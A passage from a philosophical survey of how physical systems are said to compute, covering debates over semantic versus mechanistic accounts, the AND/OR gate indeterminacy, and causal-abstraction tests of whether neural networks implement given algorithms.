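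This answer is consistent, but it means that one of two identical machines running identical programs might be computing while the other was not. Since the theorems about Turing machines would apply equally to both, a computer scientist might reasonably ask what is gained by calling only one of them a computer.

Piccinini's second argument is that we can specify ordinary computers without mentioning content. In a blog post, *Does Computation Require Representation?*, he gives the example of a digital computer that alphabetizes meaningless strings of letters. Maley replies to a similar argument about compilers, which translate programs from one language into another. A compiler's input and output strings represent instructions, and if they didn't, it would not be a compiler. The instructions needn't be for the machine running the compiler, because a compiler on one computer can translate code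 from a second for use on a third.

Maley is right about compilers and says similar points apply to sorters, but it is hard to see what the letters in Piccinini's example represent. Few people who program computers would accept the reply that the machine isn't computing.

In his review of Piccinini's book *Physical Computation*, Rescorla concedes that a machine can compute with meaningless strings. He still counts adding numbers among the computations that depend on content, and argues that we couldn't otherwise explain why anyone built a computer to do it. Piccinini can give the structuralist reply that the adder operates on numerals, which its users take to stand for numbers.

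The third argument is that semantic accounts need a non-semantic criterion anyway. Painting a picture and recording a speech both involve representations, but hardly anyone would call them computations. Distinguishing computation from other ways of handling representations apparently requires describing the process itself. A theory of mind also risks circularity if it explains what mental states represent by their computational relations and then individuates the computations by what the states represent.

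Shagrir can accept that a semantic account needs a non-semantic part, since implementation plays that role in his own account. It doesn't follow that the non-semantic part is enough. He replies that the circularity arises only if the states of all computing systems get their content in the same way, which he sees no reason to believe.

Piccinini also says that nobody should assume that states have content without explaining what having content consists in. Rescorla disagrees, because biologists and economists use concepts such as *virus* and *interest rate* without reducing them to anything simpler. He adds that even if content does depend on something non-semantic, this might be the physiology of neurons. In that case, Piccinini's argument wouldn't show that there is a medium-independent level of description between the physiology and the content.

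### Locks, sprinklers and brains

Maley's main objection is that medium independence can't separate the systems that compute from those that don't. He considers two ways to decide whether a system is medium independent.

One possible test is to see which physical properties affect the system's behaviour. A neuron's firing depends on voltage and not on colour, so the neuron passes. But a cylinder lock also passes. Its pins line up, and the cylinder turns, only if the key's cuts have the right heights in the right order. The key's colour and temperature make no difference, nor does its material, within limits. The lock also has organized parts and a function. Maley concludes that locks, torque wrenches and garden sprinklers all compute by Piccinini's definition.

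Alternatively, we might begin with a rule that mentions nothing physical, as engineers do when they design an adder. This excludes the lock. But it would also exclude brains unless we stipulated which rules they follow, because brains don't come with definitions of those rules.

Piccinini and Sonya Bahar offered two reasons to think that neural signals are medium-independent. The signals are similar whether they come from the eyes or the ears, and a silicon circuit could produce them too. Maley answers that the first point concerns what causes the signals, not the rule by which neurons process them. The second shows only that different materials can perform the same function. That is also true of corkscrews, which Piccinini counts as medium-dependent.

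The corkscrew suggests a reply to Maley, however. We can make a corkscrew from many materials, but it has to pull out corks. Similarly, a sprinkler has to spread water or some other fluid. Maley replies that a sprinkler does have the function of turning fluid at a certain pressure into a jet at a certain angle. But this leaves out why anyone wants a sprinkler, since a device that produced the same pattern in voltages would not water a lawn.

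The same reply works fairly well for Maley's example of the differential gear. In a car, this gear lets the wheels on each side turn at different speeds on a bend. The same gear did arithmetic in some mechanical computers, because one of its parts turns by half the sum of the turns of two others. Maley says the only difference is that the rotations in the computer represent something. Piccinini could say the gear's purpose also differs. A car needs its wheels to rotate, but the computer's designer could have used voltages instead of rotations if the neighbouring parts had used them too.

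The lock is a harder case. Its bolt has to hold a door shut, but the part that checks the key could be replaced by an electronic card reader, which we would naturally say computes. Piccinini might accept that the part that checks the key computes too. He already allows a grey area for simple devices that we could describe as logic gates, because their computations are trivial and most of them can't be wired together into anything larger. Accepting this would be reasonable, but his definition would then include more than he originally wanted.

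Some critics doubt that medium independence is useful for understanding brains. Rescorla says current theories of perception and movement don't use descriptions that are both non-semantic and medium-independent, and he suspects that adding them would explain nothing. Mazviita Chirimuuta argues in *The Case Against Medium Independence* (2024) that brains save energy by exploiting physical properties that depend on scale, and that no code that worked at every scale would be efficient at any of them. Even if this is true of brains, a machine might still be able to perform the same computation using far more energy.

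### What gives a part its function

The reply about sprinklers and gears relies on knowing what they are for. Shagrir thinks the whole account relies too heavily on such functions. If we ignore enough detail, we can describe even a stomach by a rule that applies to other media. The account excludes the stomach because following that rule isn't its function, so functions mostly determine which systems count as computing.

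In 2007 Piccinini stayed neutral about what functions are and left it to scientists to identify them. He later proposed that a teleological function is a stable contribution that a trait or artifact of organisms makes to one of their goals, such as survival. He wanted functions to depend on what things can do now, so he rejected theories on which evolutionary history fixes them and theories on which they depend on an observer's perspective.

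The broken adder seems to be a problem for this proposal, because it can no longer add odd numbers correctly. The best answer is probably that functions belong to types of device, as Piccinini says they do in biology and engineering. Most adders of this type do add, and the broken one gets its function from them. The answer is less clear for a unique adder that someone wired wrongly from the start. We could appeal to what the designer meant to build, but then the function depends on the designer's plan as well as on what the device can do.

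Shagrir doubts that a medium-independent process counts as computation just because it contributes to survival. Suppose that certain equilibrium points in the stomach, which we could describe without mentioning chemistry, were important for an animal's health. The stomach would then have a medium-independent process that contributed to survival, but he thinks we still wouldn't say that it computes. Similarly, networks in the immune system have a structure that helps them attack invaders. Only some scientists describe these networks as computing, and Shagrir notes that they tend to use this description when they think of the networks as processing information.

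Shagrir's other example is the visual system. Piccinini says that its function, as a computing system, is to compute a mathematical function such as Marr's filter. But an animal survives because it can find the edges of things, and Shagrir asks why the relevant function isn't to represent edges.

Piccinini can answer that one part may have several functions, each serving the next. A heart contracts to pump blood, and it pumps blood to supply the body with oxygen. Similarly, a visual mechanism might compute differences in light intensity to find edges. This seems a good answer, but it makes the part's function depend on the larger task. If we can describe that task only by saying what the system represents, then content helps determine what the part is for, even if we don't mention content when we describe what it does.

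The same worry arises for the adder. People build adders because they want to know sums, which is a goal about numbers. Piccinini could say that this content is in the users' minds and not in the circuit, but the adder's function would still depend on someone's thoughts about numbers.

### The robust mapping account

Piccinini's more recent work with Neal Anderson, an engineer at the University of Massachusetts, relies less on functions. Anderson and Piccinini, in *Introductory Remarks on The Physical Signature of Computation*, summarize their 2024 book, which asks what physical pattern a system must have in order to implement a computation. They call their answer the robust mapping account. As the Stanford Encyclopedia presents it, the account has three conditions:

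1. The system's parts must have physical states that correspond to every value of every variable in the computation.
2. Whenever the computation goes from one state to another, the physical system must go through the corresponding change.
3. Each physical state must carry as much information about the course of the computation as the computational state it corresponds to, and no more.

The third condition, which Anderson and Piccinini call physical-computational equivalence, is the most important. The Encyclopedia illustrates it with a rock in the morning sun. Suppose the rock warms from 10 degrees to 11, then 12, then 13. If we label 10 and 12 as 0, and 11 and 13 as 1, the rock goes through the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1. A NOT gate produces the same sequence if we feed its output back as its next input. If computing required only a mapping of this kind, the rock would be a NOT gate.

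One objection is that being at 10 degrees doesn't make the rock go to 11, since in the evening it would cool down instead. The third condition provides a second objection. If we know only that the gate is at 0, we can't tell whether this is the first 0 or the second, but if we know that the rock is at 12 degrees, we can tell that it is the second. The rock's temperature carries more information than the gate's state does, so the rock doesn't implement the gate.

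It isn't clear how strictly to apply this condition. A real gate's high voltage may drift slightly as the chip warms up, and with a precise enough measurement we could then learn something about how many steps the gate had taken. If that disqualified the gate, very few machines would count as computing.

In 2007 Piccinini appealed to the functions and organization of a circuit's components to explain why one way of grouping its voltages is better than another. In the new account, the third condition rules out arbitrary groupings by comparing information instead, and a system can meet all three conditions without having a function. Anderson and Piccinini add a further condition, usability, which requires that an agent could use the system to compute reliably on inputs the agent chooses. But a system that fails this condition, for instance because it is too large for anyone to operate, may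 still compute.

Marcin Miłkowski, who also defends a mechanistic account, finds this change surprising. In *Mapping Robustly Mechanisms Out*, he argues that the new account doesn't need mechanisms or medium independence. He also doubts that medium independence picks out anything special, since one can explain even the explosion of hydrogen and oxygen by how their molecules can move. Anderson and Piccinini reply that their first condition is essentially mechanistic, and that one can add their account to either a mechanistic or a semantic theory. Kersten (2026), in *Neal Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini, The Physical Signature of Computation*, still wonders whether the mechanistic account has become obsolete.

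The broken adder suggests that it hasn't. The adder's voltages follow the faulty rule as reliably as they once followed the correct one, and they seem to carry the right amount of information about it. By the three conditions alone, the broken adder appears to correctly implement the function that takes away 2 when both numbers are odd. We still have to know what the adder is for before we can call its output a mistake.

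## Can anything other than content settle which function is computed?

The three-voltage circuit can be described as computing AND, OR or a three-valued function, and Shagrir holds that the content of its states determines which one it computes. But his argument from the circuit shows at most that something outside the circuit must determine this. Some philosophers who want to keep content out of computation deny that there is anything to determine, because they think the rival descriptions describe the same computation. Others think the circuit's purpose can determine the function, and still others think the answer is relative to how the circuit is described.

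### One computation with two names

In *Neurocognitive Mechanisms* (2020), Piccinini doesn't regard the AND/OR gate as a problem. He argues that relabelling the voltages is something an observer does, and that it changes neither how the gate works nor what it can do.

Dewhurst (2016), in *Individuation Without Representation*, develops this idea by comparing two gates. The first gives 5 volts when both inputs are 5 volts and 0 volts otherwise. The second gives 0 volts when both inputs are 0 volts and 5 volts otherwise. Dewhurst agrees that nothing in the first gate makes it an AND gate rather than an OR gate, but if both gates are in the same system, we can easily tell them apart by their voltages. He thinks this is enough to say which computation each gate performs. On his view, when we call one of them AND, we are interpreting a computation that was already determinate.

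This deals with the single gate, but it separates computation from logic in a way Dewhurst himself calls counterintuitive. Most engineers would say that an AND gate on a board where 5 volts means true computes the same function as an AND gate on a board where 0 volts means true. Dewhurst agrees that we can use both gates for the same logical operation, but he doesn't think this settles whether they perform the same computation.

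He treats the three-voltage circuit in the same way. Its full table of low, medium and high voltages determines what it computes, and we get the AND and OR readings only by choosing to ignore a difference that the circuit responds to. He then compares two adders, one built from gates that distinguish two voltages and one from gates that distinguish three. He calls them "algorithmically" equivalent because we can use both to add, but denies that they are computationally equivalent.

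Shagrir's objection about the factory sensors applies here. Dewhurst hopes that experts can tell us which physical differences to ignore. If they can't, the only alternative he mentions is to accept that no two devices are computationally equivalent, and he admits that some readers would take this as a refutation of his view.

### Getting equivalence back

Fresco and Miłkowski, in *Mechanistic Computational Individuation without Biting the Bullet*, think Dewhurst gives up too much. Suppose one gate treats 0.1 to 0.5 volts as low and 0.6 to 1.0 volts as high, and another gate's ranges start at 0.11 and 0.61 volts. They count the two gates as performing the same computation because both process two digits, both consist of one processing unit, and the digits stand in the same input-output relations. A gate that works by water pressure could meet the same conditions.

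They don't require the parts of equivalent machines to be interchangeable. The IBM 709 and the IBM 7090 had the same circuit logic diagrams, but the 709 used vacuum tubes and the 7090 used transistors, so nobody could swap components between them.

However, whether the hydraulic gate performs the same computation as an electrical gate depends on how we match pressures to voltages. Suppose the hydraulic gate gives high pressure when at least one input is high, and the electrical gate gives high voltage only when both inputs are high. They perform the same computation if high pressure corresponds to low voltage, but not if it corresponds to high voltage. We can compare two voltages in the same circuit directly, but we can't compare a pressure with a voltage until we have decided which corresponds to which. Fresco and Miłkowski require the hydraulic gate's input-output relations to "correspond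 to conjunction", but we can't check this without first labelling the pressures. If we allow either matching, every AND gate performs the same computation as every OR gate.

They accept part of this result. They say two devices may be computationally equivalent even though each could be used to compute either AND or OR. Whether a device computes AND or OR depends partly on how the surrounding system uses it. They allow that this may bring in a kind of semantics, but they consider it harmless because it doesn't connect the device's states to anything outside the computing system.

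Klein also defends this approach, in "Computational Individuation: Isomorphism, Not Indeterminacy". Shagrir lists him with Dewhurst and Coelho Mollo among those who deny that the interpretation function belongs in a computational theory. Two patterns are isomorphic if we can match their elements one to one while preserving all the relations between them. The truth tables of AND and OR are isomorphic because swapping 0 and 1 throughout turns one into the other. If isomorphic patterns count as the same computation, the gate performs only one computation.

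This idea even helps with the three-voltage circuit. If we group medium with high, the output is low only when both inputs are low, and if we group medium with low, the output is high only when both inputs are high. Either way, one value appears in the output only when both inputs have it, so the two patterns are isomorphic. Someone who counts isomorphic patterns as one computation can therefore say that the circuit performs the same two-valued computation under both groupings.

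Treating AND and OR as two names for one computation seems a good answer to relabelling, but it leaves much of the problem of regrouping unsolved. It doesn't help with Shagrir's second circuit, which computes exclusive OR under one grouping and OR under the other, because no relabelling turns one of these functions into the other. Nor does it determine whether either circuit performs a two-valued or a three-valued computation.

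### Are 0 and 1 the same digit?

The philosopher F. T. Doherty argues in *Computational Individuation* (2021) that accepting the indeterminacy leads to absurdity. Her main target is pure structuralism, the view that only the pattern of causes and effects matters to a computation.

She argues that if we could tell from the pattern which digit was which, we could also tell whether the gate computed AND or OR. We can't, so the pattern doesn't distinguish the digits. But for a pure structuralist, a digit is just its place in the pattern. If 0 and 1 have the same place, they are the same digit, and binary computation requires two different digits.

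Doherty supports the second step with a short proof. If we replace every value in a system with NOT, AND and OR gates with its opposite, the AND gates become OR gates and the OR gates become AND gates, because AND and OR are duals. The NOT gates stay the same. She concludes that the exchange preserves the system's structure, and therefore that 0 and 1 have the same structural role.

The proof works only if the system contains AND and OR gates in matching positions. A single gate doesn't have this symmetry. In Dewhurst's first gate, one low input makes the output low, but the output is high only if both inputs are high. Exchanging the voltages gives a different gate, its mirror image. So low and high have different roles in the gate, even though nothing in it makes either stand for *true*. This casts doubt on Doherty's first step too, since we may be able to tell two digits apart without knowing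 which one stands for *true*.

The three-voltage circuit does have the symmetry. If we exchange low and high everywhere in its table and leave medium alone, the table stays the same. Low and high therefore have the same role in the circuit.

Doherty points out that Dewhurst can tell any two digits apart by their voltages, but that this makes it hard for him to say that devices made of different materials perform the same computation. Coelho Mollo instead individuates computations by function, so small physical differences don't matter. In his example, one device divides its voltages between 4 and 5 volts and another between 5 and 6, but they have the same table once we replace the voltages with "equivalence classes", groups of states that a device treats alike. Doherty argues that we could swap the two classes without changing their roles, so Coelho Mollo has to count them as one. She adds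 that any account of this kind needs distinctions fine enough to separate two digits but coarse enough to cover different materials.

Doherty herself, writing with Dewhurst, gives the structuralist answer in *Structuralism, indiscernibility, and physical computation* (2022). They deny that two things with the same structural role must be one thing. They take the idea from the mathematician David Hilbert, and their main example is the square roots of −1. If we exchange *i* and −*i* throughout the arithmetic of complex numbers, every true equation stays true. No structural fact distinguishes the two roots, but there are still two of them, because the theory requires two. Similarly, a binary computation requires two digits, and it doesn't matter which is which.

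We can see how this works by giving the same inputs to both of Dewhurst's gates.

| Inputs | Gate A: high only if both inputs are high | Gate B: low only if both inputs are low |
|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | low |
| low, high | low | high |
| high, low | low | high |
| high, high | high | high |

If high is 1, A is the AND gate and B is the OR gate. If low is 1, they change roles. In both cases the pair contains one gate of each kind and puts out as many 1s as it takes in. (Dewhurst says that one can interpret this pair as adding. That works if we count the 1s in the output, but not if we read the output as a binary numeral, because 1 and 1 would then give 11, which is three.)

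Doherty and Dewhurst argue that this should satisfy engineers. Someone building a machine can decide which gate to call AND, as long as the rest of the design is consistent with that choice. Someone trying to work out what an unfamiliar machine does can discover that it contains two gates with opposite roles, and there is no further fact about which is really AND.

This is a good defence against Doherty's charge, but it doesn't answer Shagrir's original question about the three-voltage circuit. Doherty and Dewhurst note that her proof covers each of the circuit's two-valued readings, and that a three-valued reading would need its own treatment. They don't say which reading gives the circuit's computation. They also admit that their account may imply that nearly everything computes, since any physical structure that fits an abstract model implements it. As one remedy, they suggest ranking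 the models by how simply they map onto the physical system.

### What the circuit is for

Piccinini holds that the function a system computes depends on its nearest surroundings, which in an animal extend no further than the sense receptors and muscle fibres. Shagrir's robot arm, with its three sizes of movement, is a problem for this view. But Piccinini also says that computing systems usually perform their "maximal task", the one that uses all the inputs and outputs they can distinguish. By this rule, the three-voltage circuit computes the three-valued function.

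Fresco, Artiga and Wolf (2025) doubt that the rule is reliable. They point out that a computer's arithmetic logic unit has more inputs than any one operation needs, because some inputs select the operation. This example isn't decisive, since Piccinini could count selecting the operation as part of the unit's task. Their other point, that natural selection doesn't guarantee an optimal design, is more persuasive, because an animal's neurons might respond to differences that the animal has no use for.

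They propose looking beyond the nearby facts when those don't settle which function is computed, and illustrate this with an imaginary plankton that has two light receptors. It drifts if both receptors are in the dark, and swims upwards if both receive bright light. In every other case, for instance if both receive dim light, it swims sideways. Its visual system therefore follows the same pattern as the three-voltage circuit, with dark, dim and bright in place of low, medium and high.

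If the plankton finds its food near the surface, the important behaviour is swimming upwards. It does this only when both receptors receive bright light, so Fresco, Artiga and Wolf say that its visual system computes AND. If it is surrounded by other plankton competing for the same food, the important behaviour is moving away. It does this when either receptor receives any light at all, so they say that the visual system computes OR. These explanations mention light, food and competitors, but they don't require anything inside the plankton to represent them.

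The second explanation is more convincing than the first. Fresco, Artiga and Wolf describe the sideways swimming in dim light as random exploration. If exploring helps the plankton find food, swimming sideways and drifting are not equally useful, and the three-valued function explains the search for food better than AND does.

A plankton might also need both to find food and to avoid competitors. They discuss a version of the example in which two internal mechanisms use the visual system's output. One responds to any movement signal and the other only to the signal for swimming upwards. In their view, the visual system can then compute both functions. This is close to Chalmers's view that one system can perform several computations, except that they count only the computations the animal has a use for.

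They hold that past selection determines what a part is for, which has odd consequences. If some of the plankton moved to a place where they no longer used their visual system's output, the visual system would stop computing, although nothing inside it had changed. If an exact copy of one of the internal mechanisms appeared by chance, the visual system wouldn't have the function of computing for that copy until the copy had helped the plankton for some time.

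In *Why go for a computation-based approach to cognitive representation*, Coelho Mollo compares computing systems to coins. A perfect counterfeit of a one-euro coin works in the same ticket machines as a real one, but it is not a euro, because it doesn't come from an authorized mint. The coin's history determines what kind of thing it is, while its physical properties explain what it does, and he thinks the same is true of computing systems. This implies that physical duplicates can differ in what they compute, but Shagrir could hardly object to that, because his own view has the same consequence.

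### Is function just content under another name?

A semantic theorist might reply that the plankton's functions amount to content. Teleosemantics, which Fresco, Artiga and Wolf call the most popular naturalistic theory of representation, explains what a state represents partly by its function. If the visual system's function is to find food, its signals may represent food.

Fresco, Artiga and Wolf answer that functions alone aren't enough for representation, since hearts and wings have functions but don't represent anything. Most versions of teleosemantics add a condition. Some require one mechanism to send a signal that another uses, and others require the system to track the same distant thing through different cues.

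The version with internal mechanisms seems to meet the first of these conditions, because the visual system sends signals that the mechanisms use. So on some theories the signals have content after all. But it wouldn't follow that their content determines which function is computed. We would still have identified the function from what the signals were for, and on these theories their content depends on what they were for.

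Function also seems more determinate than content in the case of the toad, which Coelho Mollo discusses. As with Egan's frog, the toad's evolutionary history doesn't settle what the state that triggers its tongue represents. This is a problem for a theory of content, but it needn't be one for a theory of computation, because we group the toad's neural states by whether they make it snap, whichever interpretation we choose. The states' function can therefore determine the grouping even while their content remains unsettled.

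Coelho Mollo thinks philosophers should reverse Fodor's slogan, and he quotes Miłkowski's reversed version, "there is no representation without computation". He proposes that functions determine what a system computes, and that computation then helps to explain what its states represent. This proposal would be circular if content determined the computation.

However, functions can't settle everything. Fresco, Artiga and Wolf discuss only regrouping, and it is less clear that functions help with relabelling. We can know what each of Shagrir's two robot arms is for and still not know whether to call the presence of pressure 1 or 0. Content doesn't settle this either, so functions do no worse than content here.

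### Relative to a description

In *The ~In~Determinacy of Computation*, André Curtis-Trudel (2022) accepts that the gate implements both AND and OR, but thinks it still has a determinate computation once we say how we are describing it. Curtis-Trudel calls a way of regarding a system as a computer a "labelling scheme". A system may implement several computations, each relative to a different scheme, but relative to any one scheme it has a unique computational identity. Similarly, a passenger can be still relative to the train and moving relative to the ground.

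This works for both main examples. For the gate, the scheme is either positive or negative logic. For the three-voltage circuit, the scheme also has to group the voltages, and once it does, only one function fits.

In *Computation in Context* (2024), Curtis-Trudel applies the same idea to the claim that every physical system implements every computation. Even if this were true, implementation wouldn't be trivial, because when we say that something computes, we have a particular scheme in mind. A rock might run a word processor under some scheme, but that doesn't affect whether a laptop runs one under the scheme its engineers use.

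What, then, makes one scheme the right one for explaining a particular system? If it is what the system's states represent or what they are for, this is one of the earlier answers again. If it is only the interests of whoever is explaining the system, the answer will suit a laptop better than a brain. Egan, for instance, wants a brain's computations to be as real as written texts, and Shagrir doubts that a view based on explanatory perspective would be realist enough for her.

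Schweizer, who argued that symbols don't need content to compute, relies on norms. In his normative mapping account (2019), a computational description is an interpretation that we apply to a physical system for our own purposes, and it sets a standard for the system. If an adder's carry wire breaks, we conclude that the adder is broken, not that we were wrong to describe it as an adder. Likewise, the gate is an AND gate if we hold it to the truth table for AND, and the three-voltage circuit computes whichever function we want it to.

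This plausibly describes how we treat machines, and it accounts for mistakes without adding anything to the physics. It is less convincing for animals. The retina processed light long before anyone could hold it to a standard, and scientists who ask what it computes seem to be trying to discover a fact about it.

Coelho Mollo argues in *Against Computational Perspectivalism* that views on which computation partly depends on explanatory perspectives either turn into familiar accounts that don't depend on a perspective or give an unsatisfactory picture of physical computation. Curtis-Trudel's view seems to face a similar choice. If facts about the system determine which labelling scheme is appropriate, those facts mostly settle which function it computes. If nothing determines which scheme is appropriate, two scientists who disagree about whether a circuit computes AND or OR may both be right.

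### The mapmaker

Lerchner went further in March 2026, arguing that symbolic computation is an abstraction that a "mapmaker" imposes on physical reality, not a fundamental feature of it. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) supports this conclusion with the example of the AND/OR gate, from which it infers that what any logical system computes depends on an observer's mapping. The paper concludes that computational structure alone cannot produce consciousness, because such structure has significance only for an observer.

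The claim about *any* logical system is too strong. If an observer treats the voltages as two-valued and labels every wire in the same way, reversing the labels does not change which function a self-dual circuit, such as a full adder, computes.

Observers have limited freedom in how they describe even the AND/OR gate. If we keep the same two groups of voltages and use the same labels throughout, we can describe the gate as AND or as OR, but not as exclusive or. The gate's behaviour excludes every function except those two, whether or not anyone has examined it.

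The best reply to Lerchner, though, is that the argument leaves out things other than an observer that might select a function. The gate example shows that voltages don't determine whether the gate computes AND or OR, but it doesn't follow that only an observer can. The plankton needs food whether or not anyone interprets it, and if its needs can select a function, no observer is required. To rule this out, Lerchner would have to show that nothing has a purpose until an observer assigns it one. Some philosophers believe this, but the gate example doesn't support it.

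The step to consciousness has a similar gap. Someone who thinks consciousness depends on computational structure could follow Dewhurst and say that the important structure is the pattern of causes and effects, which doesn't depend on how we label it. Regrouping is a more serious difficulty for this view. The same system contains several such patterns at once, whether or not anyone describes them, and a defender of the view would have to say which of them matter.

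### A case that could decide between function and content

Function and content usually select the same computation, so it is hard to tell which one determines it. A case in which they select different computations would be a better test. Coelho Mollo reports an argument from Robert Cummins and Tyler Burge that suggests where to find one. They argue that natural selection favours behaviour that works, and that representing the world accurately may take more of an animal's resources than it is worth.

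Suppose a small animal has a neural circuit like the three-voltage one, with an input from each eye. High activity nearly always means a hawk is overhead. Medium activity usually comes from the shadow of a leaf, but occasionally from a hawk. The animal runs for cover when the circuit's output is medium or high, because running from a leaf does it little harm and ignoring a hawk could kill it.

If we group activity levels by what the circuit is for, we should group medium with high, and the circuit computes OR. If we instead assume that a state represents whatever usually causes it, low and medium activity both represent the absence of a hawk, so we should group medium with low, and the circuit computes AND.

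If neuroscientists then explained the animal's escapes by describing the circuit as computing OR, this would be evidence for function. If they instead described it as computing AND, and attributed the unnecessary escapes to a further mechanism biased towards caution, this would be evidence for content. Both explanations would have to be of the same behaviour. Otherwise Shagrir could reply, as he did about the fruit sensor, that explaining how a system detects things and explaining how it moves may call for different functions.

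The test also works only if content isn't derived from function. A defender of teleosemantics could say that medium activity represents danger, because the animal has evolved to run from it. Content and function would then agree again, and the case couldn't show which of them settles what is computed.

The fruit sensor, the plankton and the animal with the hawk are all imaginary examples. The brainstem network that helps control eye movements is real, but it doesn't help decide between the two answers, because its signals both represent the eye's position and serve to hold the eye there.

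## When does a neural network implement a given algorithm?

Researchers can read every activation in an artificial neural network, change any of them and run the network again, whereas neuroscientists can record only some of the cells in the brainstem network that steadies the eyes. Researchers can therefore test whether an artificial network implements a given algorithm, once they have decided what counts as implementing it. They need to choose that standard carefully because, under a loose enough one, every object implements every algorithm.

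### A candle that runs a traffic light

In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary object implements every finite automaton, and John Searle gave a similar argument in 1992. A burning candle shows how such arguments work. Suppose the automaton is a traffic light that changes every minute, from red to green to amber and back to red. We call the candle's state "red" in the first and fourth minutes, "green" in the second and fifth, and "amber" in the third and sixth. The candle keeps getting shorter, so no physical state needs two labels. The labelled states also follow one another in the right order. We could label the same candle to match any other automaton that takes no inputs.

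David Chalmers answered that implementation has to be causal. If the traffic light has a button for pedestrians, its controller must have a part that the button changes, and the lights must be such that they would respond if someone pressed it, even if nobody ever does. The candle has no such part. Chalmers also divided an automaton's state into components, such as one for the button and one for the colour of the light. Separate parts of the object have to correspond to these components and affect one another in the same pattern. Otherwise, an object that gave the right outputs and kept a record of its inputs might count as an implementation, since we could treat each possible record as whatever state we needed.

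Some systems perform many computations for less suspicious reasons. Wolpert and Korbel (2025), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, argue that many systems perform infinitely many computations, depending on how we decode their states. A universal Turing machine takes a program and some data, and runs the program on the data. If we consider only the starting states that contain a certain program, the machine computes whatever that program computes. We only choose the program and the machine computes the result, whereas with the candle we have to work out the order of the lights ourselves before we can write the labels.

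### Comparing interventions

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) make Chalmers's answer more precise by treating both the network and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model consists of variables, their possible values, and rules that set each variable's value from the values of others. Intervening on a model means overriding one or more of its rules, for instance by fixing a variable at 0, and then running the model.

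Suppose τ translates states of a network *L* into states of an algorithm *H*, and ω translates interventions on *L* into interventions on *H*. Then *H* is a causal abstraction of *L* if, for every intervention *i* that ω covers,

τ(Run(*L* after *i*)) = Run(*H* after ω(*i*)).

Intervening on the network and then translating the outcome gives the same result as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm with it. In the simplest version, constructive abstraction, each variable in the algorithm corresponds to its own set of neurons, and we ignore any neurons left over.

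### A network that compares pairs

Psychologists use a matching task to test for abstract thought. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain identical objects or both contain different ones. Humans and chimpanzees can do this, but pigeons have not managed it.

An obvious algorithm sets a variable *B*₁ to 1 if the first two inputs are the same and to 0 if they aren't. It sets *B*₂ the same way for the other two inputs, and answers yes if *B*₁ and *B*₂ are equal.

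Geiger and colleagues give a small network that follows this algorithm when its inputs *x*₁ to *x*₄ are each 0 or 1. The four units in its first hidden layer calculate *x*₁ − *x*₂, *x*₂ − *x*₁, *x*₃ − *x*₄ and *x*₄ − *x*₃, and replace any negative result with 0 (an operation called ReLU). The first two units now add up to *a*, the size of the difference within the first pair, and the other two add up to *b*, the size of the difference within the second. The next layer calculates *a* − *b*, *b* − *a*, *a* and *b*, again replacing negative results with 0. The output unit adds the first two of these and subtracts 0.99 times each of the others, which gives

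*y* = ReLU(|*a* − *b*| − 0.99(*a* + *b*)).

The answer is yes if *y* is 0, and no if it is more than 0.

| Inputs | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | Before the final ReLU | *y* | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 (same, same) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 (different, same) | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 | 0.01 | no |
| 1, 0, 0, 1 (different, different) | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | −0.99 − 0.99 = −1.98 | 0 | yes |

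The minus signs are essential. If the output unit added the last two terms, the inputs in the bottom row would give 1.98, and the network would wrongly output "no".

We map the network onto the algorithm by taking *B*₁ to be 1 when the first two hidden units are equal, and *B*₂ to be 1 when the third and fourth are equal. To test this mapping, we can run the network on 1, 1, 0, 0 but give the first two hidden units the values 1 and 0, which they would have had for 1, 0, 0, 1. The output rises from 0 to 0.01, so the answer changes from yes to no. The algorithm's answer changes in the same way when *B*₁ goes from 1 to 0 and *B*₂ stays at 1. Researchers call this kind of swap an interchange intervention.

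By looking inside the network, we can rule out an algorithm that matches all its outputs. When the inputs are 0s and 1s, the right answer is yes exactly when the number of 1s is even. An algorithm that compared *x*₁ with *x*₃ and *x*₂ with *x*₄, and then compared the results, would therefore give the same answer as the network for each of the 16 inputs. But the network doesn't follow that algorithm. Its hidden units are all 0 for both 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 0, 0, although *x*₁ and *x*₃ match only in the second case, so no mapping of the hidden units can show whether *x*₁ and *x*₃ match.

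Interventions don't remove relabelling indeterminacy, though. Suppose we define *B*₁ and *B*₂ to be 1 when the inputs in a pair differ. The last step stays the same, since two values are equal exactly when their opposites are. Under this labelling, the network implements an algorithm that checks for differences rather than matches, and this algorithm passes all the same tests. In general, we can swap the values of any internal variable as long as we also adjust the rules that set it and use it.

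### Variables that no neuron holds

Trained networks are usually less tidy than this. Suppose one neuron's activation is *p* + *q* and another's is *p* − *q*. We can't work out *p* from either neuron alone, but it is half their sum. Geiger and colleagues therefore let us reversibly translate the activations into new variables before we look for the algorithm. On their account, a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some translation of the network. Which algorithms it implements then depends on which translations we allow.

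They describe an earlier experiment with a network trained on the matching task. The experimenters couldn't find sets of neurons that corresponded to the variables of the three-step algorithm, but they found the variables after rotating the space of activations, which is a linear translation.

Other translations are stranger. Suppose one unit in a circuit, *D*₁, checks whether *x*₁ and *x*₂ match, and another, *D*₂, computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. No unit compares *x*₃ with *x*₄. But if we define *B*₂ as 1 when *D*₁ and *D*₂ are equal, it has the right value for every input, and the circuit implements the three-step algorithm under this translation. Setting *B*₁ to 0 then requires setting *D*₁'s activation to 0 and also rewiring *D*₂ to check whether *x*₃ and *x*₄ differ.

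Many people would deny that this circuit follows the three-step algorithm. Geiger and colleagues are inclined to say that it does, because we can learn from the translation exactly how to control the circuit. They add that a true claim about implementation may still be a poor explanation.

### Every algorithm in every network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this standard is very easy to meet. They call the reversible translation of a network's activations an alignment map. If we allow alignment maps of any complexity, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that meets five assumptions:

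1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, there are activations that would lead to each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

The theorem covers interventions that use values the network or the algorithm would have for some input or after other interventions of this kind.

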